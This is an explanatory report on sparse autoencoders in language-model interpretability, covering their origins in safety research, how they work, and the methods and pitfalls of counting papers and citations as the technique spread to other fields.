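# How sparse autoencoders spread across research fields, 2024 to 2026: papers, venues and citations

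## Sparse autoencoders and the safety research behind them

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one. It takes the numbers that a language model computes at some point between input and output, converts them into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once, and then rebuilds the original numbers from that list. Ideally, each feature stands for one concept that a person can recognise, such as Korean text or the Golden Gate Bridge. Between 2022 and 2024, researchers worried about the safety of AI systems made SAEs a common tool of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a network's behaviour by its internal computations. Researchers in other fields, from computational biology to recommender systems, then began using them.

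### The trouble with neurons

A language model turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a long row of numbers, its activations, and transforms that row layer by layer. In some layers each number is the output of one neuron, and a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a web server) and Korean text. You learn very little from knowing that it fired, because the same activation can mean different things in different contexts, as Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* explains for a general audience.

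According to the best-known explanation, the superposition hypothesis, a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction in the space of activations and letting the directions overlap. A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are *nearly* at right angles grows exponentially with *n*. The overlap causes interference, since activating one feature looks like slightly activating several others. If each feature is rare, two are seldom active at once, so there is little interference.

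Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed this happening in a small network. They trained it to compress five features into two numbers and then recover them. When the features were almost always present, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80 percent of the time, it stored four, in two pairs whose members pointed in opposite directions. At 90 percent, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

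They said it was very unclear how far this carries over to full-sized models. Superposition probably doesn't fully explain polysemantic neurons either. Bricken and colleagues trained networks in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, and still found polysemantic neurons. They explain this with an example of one on/off neuron and four equally common features, each of which calls for a different next token. The model's average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3 (about 0.82) if the neuron fires for only one feature and ln 2 (about 0.69) if it fires for two, so training favours the polysemantic neuron.

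*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that the neurons in a transformer's MLP layers, which process each token separately, give as sparse a description of the model's computation as SAE features do. At least for those layers, the case for studying SAE features instead of neurons is weaker than it looked in 2023.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

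Suppose the hypothesis is right. Then every activation vector is a sum of a few directions drawn from a large unknown set, and the job is to find the set. An SAE does this with an encoder, which works out which features are active, and a decoder, which adds their directions back together. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, give the standard version. In lighter notation, for an activation vector $x$, it is:

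$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(E(x - b) + c)$$

$$\hat{x} = Dz + b$$

The encoder matrix $E$ has one row per feature, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. What comes out, $z$, is the list of feature activations. Each column of the decoder matrix $D$ is the direction of one feature, so $\hat{x}$ is a sum of the active directions, each scaled by its activation. The vectors $b$ and $c$ are offsets. Training adjusts the matrices and the offsets together to make this loss small:

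$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the feature activations times a constant $\lambda$ that the researcher picks. This penalty makes the list sparse, because without it the autoencoder could spread each vector over hundreds of features. Researchers don't specify which concepts the SAE should find. They name the features afterwards, by looking at the text that activates them.

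A small example, with values chosen by hand, shows the steps. The activation is $x = (3, 4, 2)$, there are six features, $b$ is zero, and the encoder uses the same six directions as the decoder.

| Feature | Direction | Direction · x | Offset | Sum | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | 3 | −4 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | (0, 1, 0) | 4 | −4 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 1) | 2 | 0 | 2 | **2** |
| 4 | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 5 | 0 | 5 | **5** |
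| 5 | (0, −0.6, 0.8) | −0.8 | 0 | −0.8 | 0 |
| 6 | (−0.8, 0, 0.6) | −1.2 | 0 | −1.2 | 0 |

Two of the six features are active, and the decoder returns 2 × (0, 0, 1) + 5 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (3, 4, 2), which is exactly the original. If feature 4 fires on Korean text and feature 3 on citations, the six activations can be read as "a lot of Korean, some citation", while the original three numbers were not readable. Features 1, 2 and 3 with activations 3, 4 and 2 would also rebuild $x$ perfectly, but the penalty would be higher because those activations add up to 9 instead of 7.

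The same example shows a flaw in the L1 penalty. With $\lambda = 1$, the perfect reconstruction has an error of 0 and a penalty of 7, for a total loss of 7. Lowering both activations by 0.5, to 1.5 and 4.5, raises the error to 0.5 but reduces the penalty to 6, for a total loss of 6.5. So training settles on activations that are systematically too small. Statisticians have known about this shrinkage in L1-penalised regression since the 1990s.

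Gao and colleagues avoided shrinkage by replacing the penalty with a *top-k* rule, which keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the rest to zero. With $k = 2$, the rule keeps the 2 and the 5 in the "Sum" column above at full strength. It also lets the researcher set the number of active features directly instead of adjusting $\lambda$ by trial and error. The drawback is that every token gets exactly $k$ features, however simple or complicated it is, which Gao and colleagues thought was probably suboptimal. *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026), a study of reasoning in language models, still uses the rule, explicitly to get rid of shrinkage.

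However, a low loss does not prove that the features mean anything. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) reports that the usual quality scores are broadly similar whether the transformer is trained or still has its random starting weights. A good score is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found something the model learned.

### Six works and the reasons their authors gave

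Six works, called the origin works here, took this method from a conjecture about toy networks to the largest commercial models. The first was *Toy Models of Superposition*, published in September 2022 by a team at the AI company Anthropic with a co-author at Harvard. Elhage and colleagues gave an explicit safety motive, which was to find grounds for confidence that a model will never do things like "deliberately deceive". They thought a complete list of the model's features would be a big step towards that, because one could then check that certain mechanisms do not exist. Superposition prevents anyone from writing that list. One of the three remedies they proposed was to leave the model alone and work out its overlapping directions afterwards, and SAEs were later used to do this.

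In December 2022 Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge tried that remedy in *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, an interim report from Conjecture, a company working on AI safety. They made artificial activations from known features, with twice as many features as dimensions, and were slightly surprised that a plain autoencoder with an L1 penalty recovered the features. The results on a small, real language model were unclear. The report opens with a scientific problem, that polysemantic neurons block simple explanations, and turns to safety at the end, where they ask whether to carry on "in light of our AI safety goals". They worried that extracting a large model's features might cost more than training the model. One of them later guessed that the report had saved Anthropic's line of research between 0.1 and 4 months.

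The same author supervised the next paper, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, from September 2023. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) trained SAEs on two small open models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, and had a language model write and score a description of each feature. The features scored better than neurons, random directions and two standard statistical decompositions, although the advantage shrank in later layers and nearly vanished in the last. At this size, a training run took under an hour on one graphics processor. The reconstructions lost some information, since replacing one layer's activations with their reconstruction raised the smaller model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) from 25 to 40.

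The paper's main motivation is safety. Its introduction cites the risk that AIs might deceive people, and its conclusion describes "enumerative safety", a guarantee against dangerous behaviour based on a full list of features, as an ambitious dream. The paper's affiliations and funding are also connected to safety research, and include the Bristol AI Safety Centre, Apollo Research (a safety organisation), the alignment training programme MATS and the Long Term Future Fund.

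Anthropic's own demonstration followed within weeks, on 4 October 2023. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken and colleagues took a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons and decomposed their activity into 4,096 features in the run they studied most closely. They had tried classic dictionary-learning algorithms but preferred the SAE, partly because it can handle very large datasets (theirs had 8 billion activation vectors) and partly because a stronger algorithm might find features that the model itself cannot use. They open with the scientific aim of reasoning about a whole network from its parts. Safety comes up there only in passing, in a list of uses for a good decomposition that includes monitoring a model for particular features.

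In the second sentence of *Scaling Monosemanticity* (May 2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues wrote that the major concern about the earlier result was that the method might not scale to state-of-the-art models and so could not contribute to AI safety in practice. They responded by training SAEs with up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, a model Anthropic was then selling. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token. The SAEs had features for the Golden Gate Bridge, security holes in code, lying and power-seeking. The authors warned against reading much into the features for lying and power-seeking, since a model can represent lying without telling lies. About 65 percent of the features in the largest SAE were dead, meaning they never activated across a sample of ten million tokens.

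*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, published by OpenAI in June 2024, showed how to avoid much of that waste. Besides the top-k rule, Gao and colleagues introduced training changes that left only 7 percent of features dead in an SAE with 16 million features, trained on GPT-4. But when GPT-4 ran on the SAE's reconstructed activations, it predicted text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's computing power.

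The main text of *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* gives no safety reason for the work. The only signs of one are a footnote crediting OpenAI's Superalignment team and an appendix that mentions "safety relevant latents" for profanity and child sexual content. OpenAI gives the reason in a companion post, *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024), which argues that engineers can reason about a car's safety because they design and test its parts, and that nobody can yet do the same for a neural network. Someone who learned the method only from the technical paper could easily miss its connection to safety.

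Most of these works first appeared on websites rather than in a journal or at a conference. Anthropic published its three on Transformer Circuits, its interpretability team's website, and Conjecture posted its report on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for alignment researchers. Citation databases handle such pages badly. The other two works began as preprints. Cunningham and colleagues presented theirs as a poster at a NeurIPS workshop, and then in the main programme of ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, in 2024. The ICLR version has a different first author, so the paper is also cited as Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024). Gao and colleagues published theirs at ICLR in 2025.

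### Older mathematics, newer use

All six teams acknowledge that they didn't invent sparse coding. Gao and colleagues trace the idea of describing a signal with a few elements from an oversized dictionary to Mallat and Zhang in 1993. In 1996 Olshausen and Field learned such a dictionary from natural images. Its elements resembled the receptive fields of cells in the visual cortex, which made the method influential in neuroscience as well as image processing. Engineers were training sparse autoencoders by 2007, and Makhzani and Frey described the k-sparse autoencoder, which uses a top-k rule, in 2013. Those networks mostly learned directly from data such as images, to produce useful inputs for another task. Some papers still use the term in this older sense, which doesn't involve examining the inside of another model.

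Yun, Chen, Olshausen and LeCun applied dictionary learning to transformer language models in 2021, before any of the six works. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge the similarity but say the Conjecture report motivated them. So the "safety origin" of SAEs can only refer to one use of them, training an SAE on a model's activations to get a readable inventory of what the model represents. Safety researchers did not supply the mathematics, and a biologist or vision researcher can fairly cite Olshausen and Field for it.

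The influence of this safety research is easy to see within interpretability. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* introduces SAEs in its first sentence and cites four of the six works together. A paper on proteins or product recommendations might cite the same four, cite only the work that first brought SAEs into its own field, or cite research from the 1990s and omit the safety work. What does the publication record show when a method leaves the community that developed it?

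## How the papers and citations can be counted, and where counts go wrong

Measuring how sparse autoencoders (SAEs) spread across research fields requires a citation study. Someone has to choose search terms, collect the papers, remove false hits, assign each paper to a field, match its references to the works they refer to, and compute a measure. A mistake at any step changes the final number, and most of the steps are harder than usual for SAEs.

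Nobody appears to have published such a study of SAEs. A search of preprints from June 2025 onwards found none, though it could have missed an older study or one published in a journal. The nearest match, *How Do LLMs Encode Scientific Quality?* (2026), uses SAE features to examine how language models represent research quality, but it doesn't count papers about SAEs. There are good studies of neighbouring subjects, and their methods and mistakes are relevant to counting SAE papers too.

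### Finding the papers

A title search for "sparse autoencoder" would miss three of the six origin works that made the method popular: *Toy Models of Superposition*, *Towards Monosemanticity* and *Scaling Monosemanticity*.

Searching abstracts is better, provided the database has them. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) gathered 49,725 papers from seven AI conferences but couldn't find abstracts for 1,121 of them. Of these, 801 were from NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, and made up about 5 percent of its papers.

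Even with a complete set of abstracts, a search for sparse autoencoders misses papers that use closely related methods, such as transcoders. A transcoder is built much like an SAE, but it predicts the output of part of a model from its input instead of reconstructing a single set of activations. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026) uses transcoders to study how small language models plan rhymes. Its abstract doesn't mention sparse autoencoders, but the paper cites three of the six origin works.

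All of these gaps make a count too low, but false hits make it too high. One false hit is *Prediction of miRNAs and diseases association based on sparse autoencoder and MLP* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), which predicts which microRNAs (short RNA molecules that regulate genes) play a part in which diseases. It starts with a table of 495 microRNAs and 383 diseases, with a 1 for each of the 5,430 known links and a 0 everywhere else. A sparse autoencoder compresses each microRNA's row of 383 numbers to 128, and a second autoencoder does the same for the diseases. An ordinary neural network then uses the compressed rows, along with data on how similar the microRNAs are to one another and how similar the diseases are, to predict whether a given pair belongs together. Its predictions were right 94.61 percent of the time.

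This is a sparse autoencoder in the older sense, and nobody tries to interpret any of the 128 numbers. It also represents its input in fewer dimensions, whereas the SAEs in the origin works use more dimensions than their input has.

In the same year, Elana Simon and James Zou released InterPLM. They trained SAEs on the activations of ESM-2, a language model for protein sequences, and looked for features that match known biology, such as binding sites. Both are 2024 papers on molecular biology with "sparse autoencoder" in the title, so no simple search would tell them apart, but only InterPLM involves the method this report tracks.

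The abbreviation "SAE" is a worse search term than the full name because it also stands for stacked autoencoder, which is several autoencoders layered together, and sequential autoencoder, which handles data that unfold over time. In clinical research it usually means "serious adverse event", which would ruin a count of medical papers. Some networks are both stacked and sparse. *SOSAE* (2025), short for "self-organizing sparse autoencoder", cites one that detects intrusions into computer networks, along with a plain sparse autoencoder that helps to diagnose Parkinson's disease from voice recordings. The older usage is still current, so restricting a search to recent years doesn't exclude it.

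### Correcting the count by hand

The usual remedy is to read a sample. Suppose a search for biology papers returns 800 hits (all numbers in this example are invented). You read 100 of them, chosen at random, and find that 62 interpret a model. The estimate is then 62% of 800, or 496 papers. A sample of 100 has a margin of error of nearly 10 percentage points either way, so the true number is probably between 420 and 570.

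That corrects for false hits but not for papers the search missed. To estimate how many it missed, you need a list of relevant papers from a different source, such as a survey article. If the list has 50 papers and the search found 40 of them, the search finds about 80 percent of relevant papers, and the estimate rises to 496 / 0.8, or 620.

The sample should also be separate for each year, because the share of hits that interpret a model changes. If 5 percent of 200 hits for 2022 interpret a model, and 85 percent of 400 hits for 2025 do, the raw count doubles while the number of relevant papers rises from 10 to 340. An uncorrected count therefore overstates how common the method is, especially in the early years, and greatly understates its growth.

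A language model can help screen a large collection of papers. Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers and used 216 keywords to find candidates on AI safety or AI ethics. They tested the keywords on 225 papers they had labelled by hand. A language model then checked each candidate, leaving 6,442 papers. A similar method would probably work for SAEs, since the language model would only need to check whether a paper's autoencoder takes its input from inside another model.

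### Assigning papers to fields

Showing that a method has spread to biology requires deciding which papers count as biology. *We are Who We Cite* (Wahle, Ruas and colleagues, 2023) used a classifier from Semantic Scholar, a free search engine for research papers. The classifier assigns each paper to one or more of 23 broad fields based on its title and abstract, with 86 percent accuracy.

A 14 percent error rate is good enough for large fields but risky for small ones. Suppose a classifier with that error rate in each field sorts 1,000 SAE papers, 950 from computer science and 50 from biology. It would lose 7 of the biology papers and misplace 133 of the computer science papers. If a tenth of those 133 were labeled biology, the biology count would be 56, close to the true 50, but nearly a quarter of the papers in it would be from computer science. Computer scientists are more likely to know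 the interpretability literature, so biology would seem to cite the origin works more often than it does.

The 23 fields are also too broad for this subject. Language-model research, computer vision and recommender systems all count as computer science, so SAEs could spread from the first to the other two without producing any citations between fields.

Finer categories are harder to predict. In *From Insights to Actions*, Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier to sort papers into the tracks of language-processing conferences, such as machine translation or question answering. Of 27 tracks, they could predict only 11 well enough to keep. On those and a catch-all category, the classifier had an F1 score of 0.61, where 1 would mean no false hits and no misses. On two further test sets, meant to check how well it recognised interpretability papers, its accuracy was 78.1 and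 87.8 percent. They defend the low overall score by arguing that many papers could plausibly go in several tracks. This is fair, but it also means that some tracks cannot be clearly separated.

Ready-made counts avoid this work. The Emerging Technology Observatory, a project at Georgetown University, publishes a research almanac with yearly article and citation counts for AI as a whole and for some of its subfields, including AI safety. These counts can provide a background growth rate for comparison, but they can't show how SAEs spread, because a subfield is too broad to track a single method and the data end in 2024, when other fields had only just begun to use SAEs.

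### Matching references to works

To count citations, a database has to match each reference to a record of the cited work, by an identifier if there is one and otherwise by title, authors and year. OpenAlex, a free catalogue run by the non-profit OurResearch, records each work's title, authors, institutions, venue, date and topics, and lists the other OpenAlex records that the work cites. A reference with no matching record is left out of that list, with nothing to show that it is missing.

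Four of the six origin works first appeared as web pages. *Scaling Monosemanticity*, online since May 2024, reached arXiv, the main preprint server, only in May 2026. Until then, anyone citing it had a web address but no preprint or journal record, so citation counts from those years are likely to be too low. The preprint helps with that, but a database that takes its date from arXiv will file the paper under 2026, two years after people began citing it. A study limited to works published by 2024 would then leave it out, and a calculation of how quickly other fields picked it up would produce negative delays.

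Real reference lists contain many smaller problems. Here are three lists from 2026 besides Jacopin's. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) presents a small language model whose neurons are sparse by design. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) presents a much larger one trained around a library of named concepts. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues, 2026) compares the concepts that different models learn. All of these researchers work on interpretability, so they are familiar with the literature. A dash means the work is not in the list.

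| Origin work | Korznikov and colleagues | Madsen and colleagues | Jacopin | Dhimoila and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Toy Models of Superposition* | arXiv, 2022 | arXiv, 2022 | – | Transformer Circuits Thread, 2022 |
| Conjecture's interim report | AI Alignment Forum, "volume 6, pages 12–13" | – | – | – |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Cunningham first, arXiv, 2023 | Huben first, ICLR, 2024 | Cunningham first, arXiv, 2023, with an extra word in the title | Huben first, ICLR, 2024 |
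| *Towards Monosemanticity* | Transformer Circuits Thread, 2023 | Transformer Circuits Thread, "2(5):6", listed twice | "Anthropic Research", 2023 | Transformer Circuits Thread, 2023 |
| *Scaling Monosemanticity* | – | Templeton as the only author, Anthropic, 2024 | "Anthropic Research", 2024 | – |
| Gao and colleagues | ICLR, 2025 | ICLR, 2025 | – | ICLR, 2025 |

The most serious problem is the change of first author in the row for Cunningham and colleagues. A search for "Cunningham 2023" finds only two of the four lists, and a search for "Huben 2024" finds only the other two. Searching for the preprint's third author doesn't help, because he appears as Logan Riggs, Logan Smith and Logan Riggs Smith. Jacopin's version adds the word "linguistic" to the title, so a program that requires an exact match could miss it.

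Looser matching can make the count too high. Korznikov and colleagues also cite a "Huben 2024", but theirs is a forum post about a model trained on the board game Othello. Its title and the ICLR paper's title both include the words "sparse autoencoders find", so a program that matches on the surname, the year and a few words of the title would merge the two.

Madsen and colleagues list *Towards Monosemanticity* twice in their references, as 2023a and 2023b, with identical details. Counting references therefore gives two citations from one paper, so it is safer to count citing papers. Both entries also include "2(5):6", which looks like a volume, issue and page number, though Anthropic's website has none of these. Such details make web publications look like journal articles, and a program that uses them to classify publications will overstate how much of the safety work was formally published.

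Counts by venue can also go wrong when one venue has two names. These lists use both "Transformer Circuits Thread" and "Anthropic Research" for the same website, so a ranking of venues would split its citations and place it too low. If a reference names only Templeton, a count by author will miss the co-authors. Three of the lists cite the ICLR version of Gao and colleagues' paper, but *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) cites the 2024 preprint. If a database keeps the two versions apart, each will show fewer citations than the work has in total, and a table of citations by venue will depend on which version it uses.

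Most of these errors lower the count for the origin works. If a database shows few links from biology to safety research, the low number may therefore be partly due to clerical errors. Wrong merges, duplicates and, in some workshop submissions, references to papers that don't exist raise the count.

### How evenly the citations spread

Once the references are collected, one can compute the share of citations that goes to each field. Wahle and colleagues did this to study how far natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with human language, exchanges ideas with other fields. They took 76,745 papers from the ACL Anthology, the main archive of NLP research, and traced 3.1 million citations from these papers and 1.8 million to them. About 82 percent of the outgoing citations went to computer science, 7.6 percent to linguistics and less than 3 percent each to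 mathematics and psychology. In 1990, the share for computer science was 54 percent.

To put the spread into one number they propose the citation field diversity index (CFDI):

$$\mathrm{CFDI} = 1 - \sum_f p_f^2$$

Here $p_f$ is the share of citations that go to field $f$. The sum is the probability that two citations, drawn at random, go to the same field, so the CFDI is the probability that they go to different ones. It is 0 if every citation goes to one field. With 23 fields it can reach 1 − 1/23, or about 0.96, if each gets an equal share. Here is the calculation for two invented sets of shares:

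| Field | Narrow: share | Squared | Broad: share | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 0.80 | 0.6400 | 0.40 | 0.1600 |
| Biology | 0.10 | 0.0100 | 0.30 | 0.0900 |
| Medicine | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.20 | 0.0400 |
| Mathematics | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.10 | 0.0100 |
| Sum | 1.00 | 0.6550 | 1.00 | 0.3000 |
| **CFDI** | | **0.345** | | **0.700** |

The index works equally well in the other direction, on the fields that citations come from. This version suits SAEs because it shows which fields cite the origin works.

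The study's best-known result is a fall in its index from 0.58 in 1980 to 0.31 in 2022, which Wahle and colleagues describe in the abstract as a decline in NLP's engagement with other fields. But in the body of the paper, 0.31 is the value for incoming citations, so it describes who cites NLP rather than whom NLP cites. The index for outgoing citations also fell, but by only 0.18.

The reported overall outgoing CFDI of 0.57 also seems too high. If 81.8 percent of the citations go to computer science, that share alone adds 0.818², or 0.67, to the sum of squared shares, so the CFDI can't be higher than 0.33. The 0.57 must come from a different weighting of the citations or from a mistake. The direction of the trend is more believable than the values, because the raw shares show the same trend.

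For SAEs, the CFDI has a more basic weakness: it ignores which field has which share. Swapping computer science and biology in the "narrow" column still gives 0.345, although a method used mostly in biology has spread much further from its origin. The index also misses any movement within computer science. It would be useful alongside a table of shares but a poor substitute for one.

### What a citation is worth

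Research can be cited often and still have very little influence. Critics had complained that interpretability and analysis research has little effect on how people build models. Mosbach and colleagues tested this complaint, defining such research as any work that tries to understand how language models behave or what goes on inside them. They took every paper published from 2018 to 2023 at ACL and EMNLP, two leading NLP conferences, and used Semantic Scholar to add all the papers that these cite and all the papers that cite them, which produced a graph of 185,384 papers.

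Most citations to interpretability papers came from outside the subfield. A randomly chosen interpretability paper from 2023 had a 57.1 percent chance of having more citations than a randomly chosen machine translation paper from the same year.

The team then noted the themes of 556 papers by hand from their titles and abstracts. (One section of the paper gives the figure as 585 because it adds 29 papers named in a survey.) The largest group was 456 papers from outside the subfield, each marked by Semantic Scholar as highly influenced by one of the ten most-cited interpretability papers. More than a third of these proposed a new method, so interpretability work did influence research outside the subfield. But of the 50 most-cited papers outside interpretability, 28 were not highly influenced by any interpretability work. People most often cite the leading interpretability papers as background.

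The same distinction applies to SAEs. One protein researcher may train an SAE with the top-k rule and cite Gao and colleagues, while another cites *Towards Monosemanticity* in a list of AI developments. Both add one to a citation count. Mosbach and colleagues' combination of a large citation graph with a smaller amount of reading is probably the best model for a full study of SAEs, but their own data can't provide one because the conference papers stop at 2023, when the method was new. Mosbach and colleagues also warn that they may have missed influential work on the Alignment Forum, LessWrong and Anthropic's website. Their survey of 138 people in NLP partly made up for this, because respondents could name blog posts.

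### Co-authors instead of citations

Roytburg and Miller used co-authorship instead of citations to measure the distance between researchers in AI safety, who worry about loss of control over powerful systems, and researchers in AI ethics, who worry about bias and other present harms. Two authors were connected in their network if they had written a paper together, and 83.1 percent of the connections joined people from the same camp. Of the pairs with one author from each camp, 16.9 percent could reach each other within five steps. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the camp labels at random, the figure was 21.5 percent, so the network's shape alone does not explain the separation.

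Their evidence that the exchange between the two camps depends on a few people is also weaker than it sounds. The best-connected 1 percent of authors lie on 58.0 percent of the shortest paths between the camps, but the figure is still 52.9 percent when the labels are shuffled, so most of the concentration would be there even without the camps.

They give several reasons for preferring co-authorship to citations. People who write a paper together have engaged with each other's research, while a citation is a noisy sign that someone has absorbed an idea. AI papers also tend to have many authors, which makes the co-authorship network dense. Citations have a direction, which makes it harder to measure the distance between two groups. The finding that interpretability papers are mostly cited as background gives some support to the point about noise.

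Tracing how a method spreads, however, requires knowing who learned from whom, which co-authorship links can't show. They also miss learning by reading, which is how a biologist would normally come across a paper by Anthropic. If ten biology laboratories took up SAEs after reading *Towards Monosemanticity*, and none had worked with anyone at Anthropic, the co-authorship network would show no connection. Roytburg and Miller acknowledge that their method misses this kind of influence.

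Two of their other choices would cause bigger problems here than in the original study. They kept only authors with at least two papers in the collection, which left 4,564 out of 20,690. Here, that rule would exclude anyone from another field who has published only one SAE paper. They also left out preprints because these have not been peer reviewed, many reappear as conference papers, and there was no practical way to collect all the relevant ones without distorting the network. These reasons are sensible, but excluding preprints would leave only two of the six origin works, those by Cunningham and colleagues and by Gao and colleagues.

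Co-authorship is still worth recording as a second kind of evidence. When a safety researcher helps to write a protein paper, that person brings the method to the new field, and the reference list may not show it.

### Reading the reference lists

No one has applied any of these designs to SAEs, so the evidence on individual fields comes from a much smaller reference-list check. It covers language-model research, computer vision, computational biology, medical imaging and recommender systems. For each paper, the check records the venue, the authors' institutions, which of the six origin works the authors cite, and whether they mention AI safety or alignment. The last two items require reading the full paper, because abstracts rarely include them.

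Papers are chosen by subject, for example SAEs and proteins, and the list is final before anyone looks at the references. A search for "Towards Monosemanticity" and "protein" would find only papers that mention *Towards Monosemanticity*, so protein researchers would seem to credit the safety literature even if most of them don't. Starting from a database's list of papers that cite an origin work has the same flaw, as does dropping a paper later because its references are inconvenient.

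Reading the papers solves several problems that databases have. A reader can see that the "Anthropic Research" in Jacopin's list is the Transformer Circuits website, that Cunningham 2023 and Huben 2024 are the same work, and that Huben's post on Othello is a different one. A reader can also notice an intermediary citation, where a paper credits an earlier adopter in its own field and none of the origin works. If a protein paper cites only InterPLM for the method, a direct count misses its connection to safety research, which runs through InterPLM.

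Counting mentions of "alignment" can also mislead, because the word has several meanings. Dhimoila and colleagues use it throughout their paper to refer to whether the concepts in one model match those in another. Biologists align sequences, and people in medical imaging align scans. A program that searched for the word would wrongly count such papers as concerned with AI safety.

The main limitation of this check is its small sample. If four out of six papers in a field cite an origin work, the true share could be anywhere from about 22 to 96 percent, even if the six were chosen at random. The sample is also not random, because search engines rank some papers above others and full texts are easier to get for preprints and open-access articles than for paywalled papers. This probably tilts the sample towards authors close to machine learning. These authors are also the most likely to know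 the origin works, so the check may overstate how often a field cites those works. It can show that a pattern exists, such as credit that passes through an intermediary, but not how common it is.

A missing citation is also hard to interpret. The authors may never have heard of the safety work, may have run out of space, or may have thought Olshausen and Field deserved the credit. Even a perfect citation database wouldn't show which reason applied.

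## Language-model research: from web posts to large conferences

SAEs spread within language-model research before they reached biology or medicine. The safety researchers who made the method popular and the language-processing researchers who had studied language models for years hardly read each other's work. SAE papers now appear in both groups' venues, and the way these papers cite the safety work gives a baseline for comparing other fields.

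### Two communities

*Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) describes how the split came about. The older group, from NLP, studied what neural networks learn about the structure of language from 2016 onward. In 2018 it held the first BlackboxNLP workshop, which immediately became one of the most popular at the ACL conferences. ACL added an interpretability track in 2020.

The newer group started out in computer vision. In 2020 Chris Olah, who was on an OpenAI team explaining image models neuron by neuron, coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish the team's work from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that influenced a classification. The distinction made sense for image models, but when members of the team moved to Anthropic and turned to language models in 2021, they entered a field where others already studied neurons and internal representations.

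Many who joined them came from outside NLP, and some from outside machine learning. They often joined because they believed language models could threaten humanity's existence and that understanding the models would lower the risk. Until mid-2023 they shared most of their results on blogs, on the discussion sites LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, in chat groups and at invitation-only workshops. Some opposed publishing at all because it might speed up dangerous capabilities. Many NLP researchers didn't know this community was growing. When its papers began to appear at conferences, several complained on social media that the newcomers were reinventing old methods.

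SAEs fit the pattern, as *Towards Monosemanticity* prompted a lot of follow-up work among mechanistic researchers, although NLP researchers had been publishing on sparse representations since at least 2018. Saphra and Wiegreffe sort papers by how the lead authors entered the field, and they use tweets as some of their evidence. Their history is informed but doesn't include figures for the size of either group.

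In 2024, Saphra and Wiegreffe found that mechanistic researchers published at general machine-learning conferences but still avoided NLP venues. The groups have since moved closer together. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) has authors from safety organisations such as Apollo Research, companies such as Google DeepMind, and universities including Harvard, MIT and Northeastern. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which Saphra co-wrote, describes scattered research communities converging under the name "mechanistic interpretability". But a shared name is weak evidence of shared work because, as Saphra and Wiegreffe had pointed out, the label also attracts students and grants.

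They also thought that safety researchers might one day stop studying the subject and that others would continue. Some safety teams have lost interest in SAEs, but researchers have kept publishing papers on them.

### A survey of 138 studies

The best available collection of SAE papers in this field is in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, by Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) at the University of Luxembourg. They searched Google Scholar, Semantic Scholar and the ACL Anthology for work up to 12 October 2026 on SAEs, dictionary learning, feature circuits and related subjects. The search returned 199 records. They merged five pairs of duplicate or overlapping versions, which left 194, then excluded 56 after checking scope and sources, which left 138 studies. The table gives the main topic of each.

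| Main topic | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature methodology | 0 | 4 | 13 | 16 | 33 |
| Dictionary (SAE) design | 1 | 5 | 12 | 10 | 28 |
| Circuits and reasoning | 0 | 5 | 6 | 9 | 20 |
| Safety and alignment | 0 | 2 | 6 | 9 | 17 |
| Knowledge and retrieval | 0 | 1 | 5 | 6 | 12 |
| Speech and multimodal models | 0 | 0 | 1 | 11 | 12 |
| Linguistic structure | 0 | 0 | 5 | 3 | 8 |
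| Text analysis | 0 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 8 |
| **All** | **1** | **18** | **53** | **66** | **138** |

Lamsiyah and colleagues warn against reading the bottom row as a growth curve. They date each study by the version they cite, so a 2024 preprint that a conference published in 2025 may appear under 2025. The column for the last year also stops in October.

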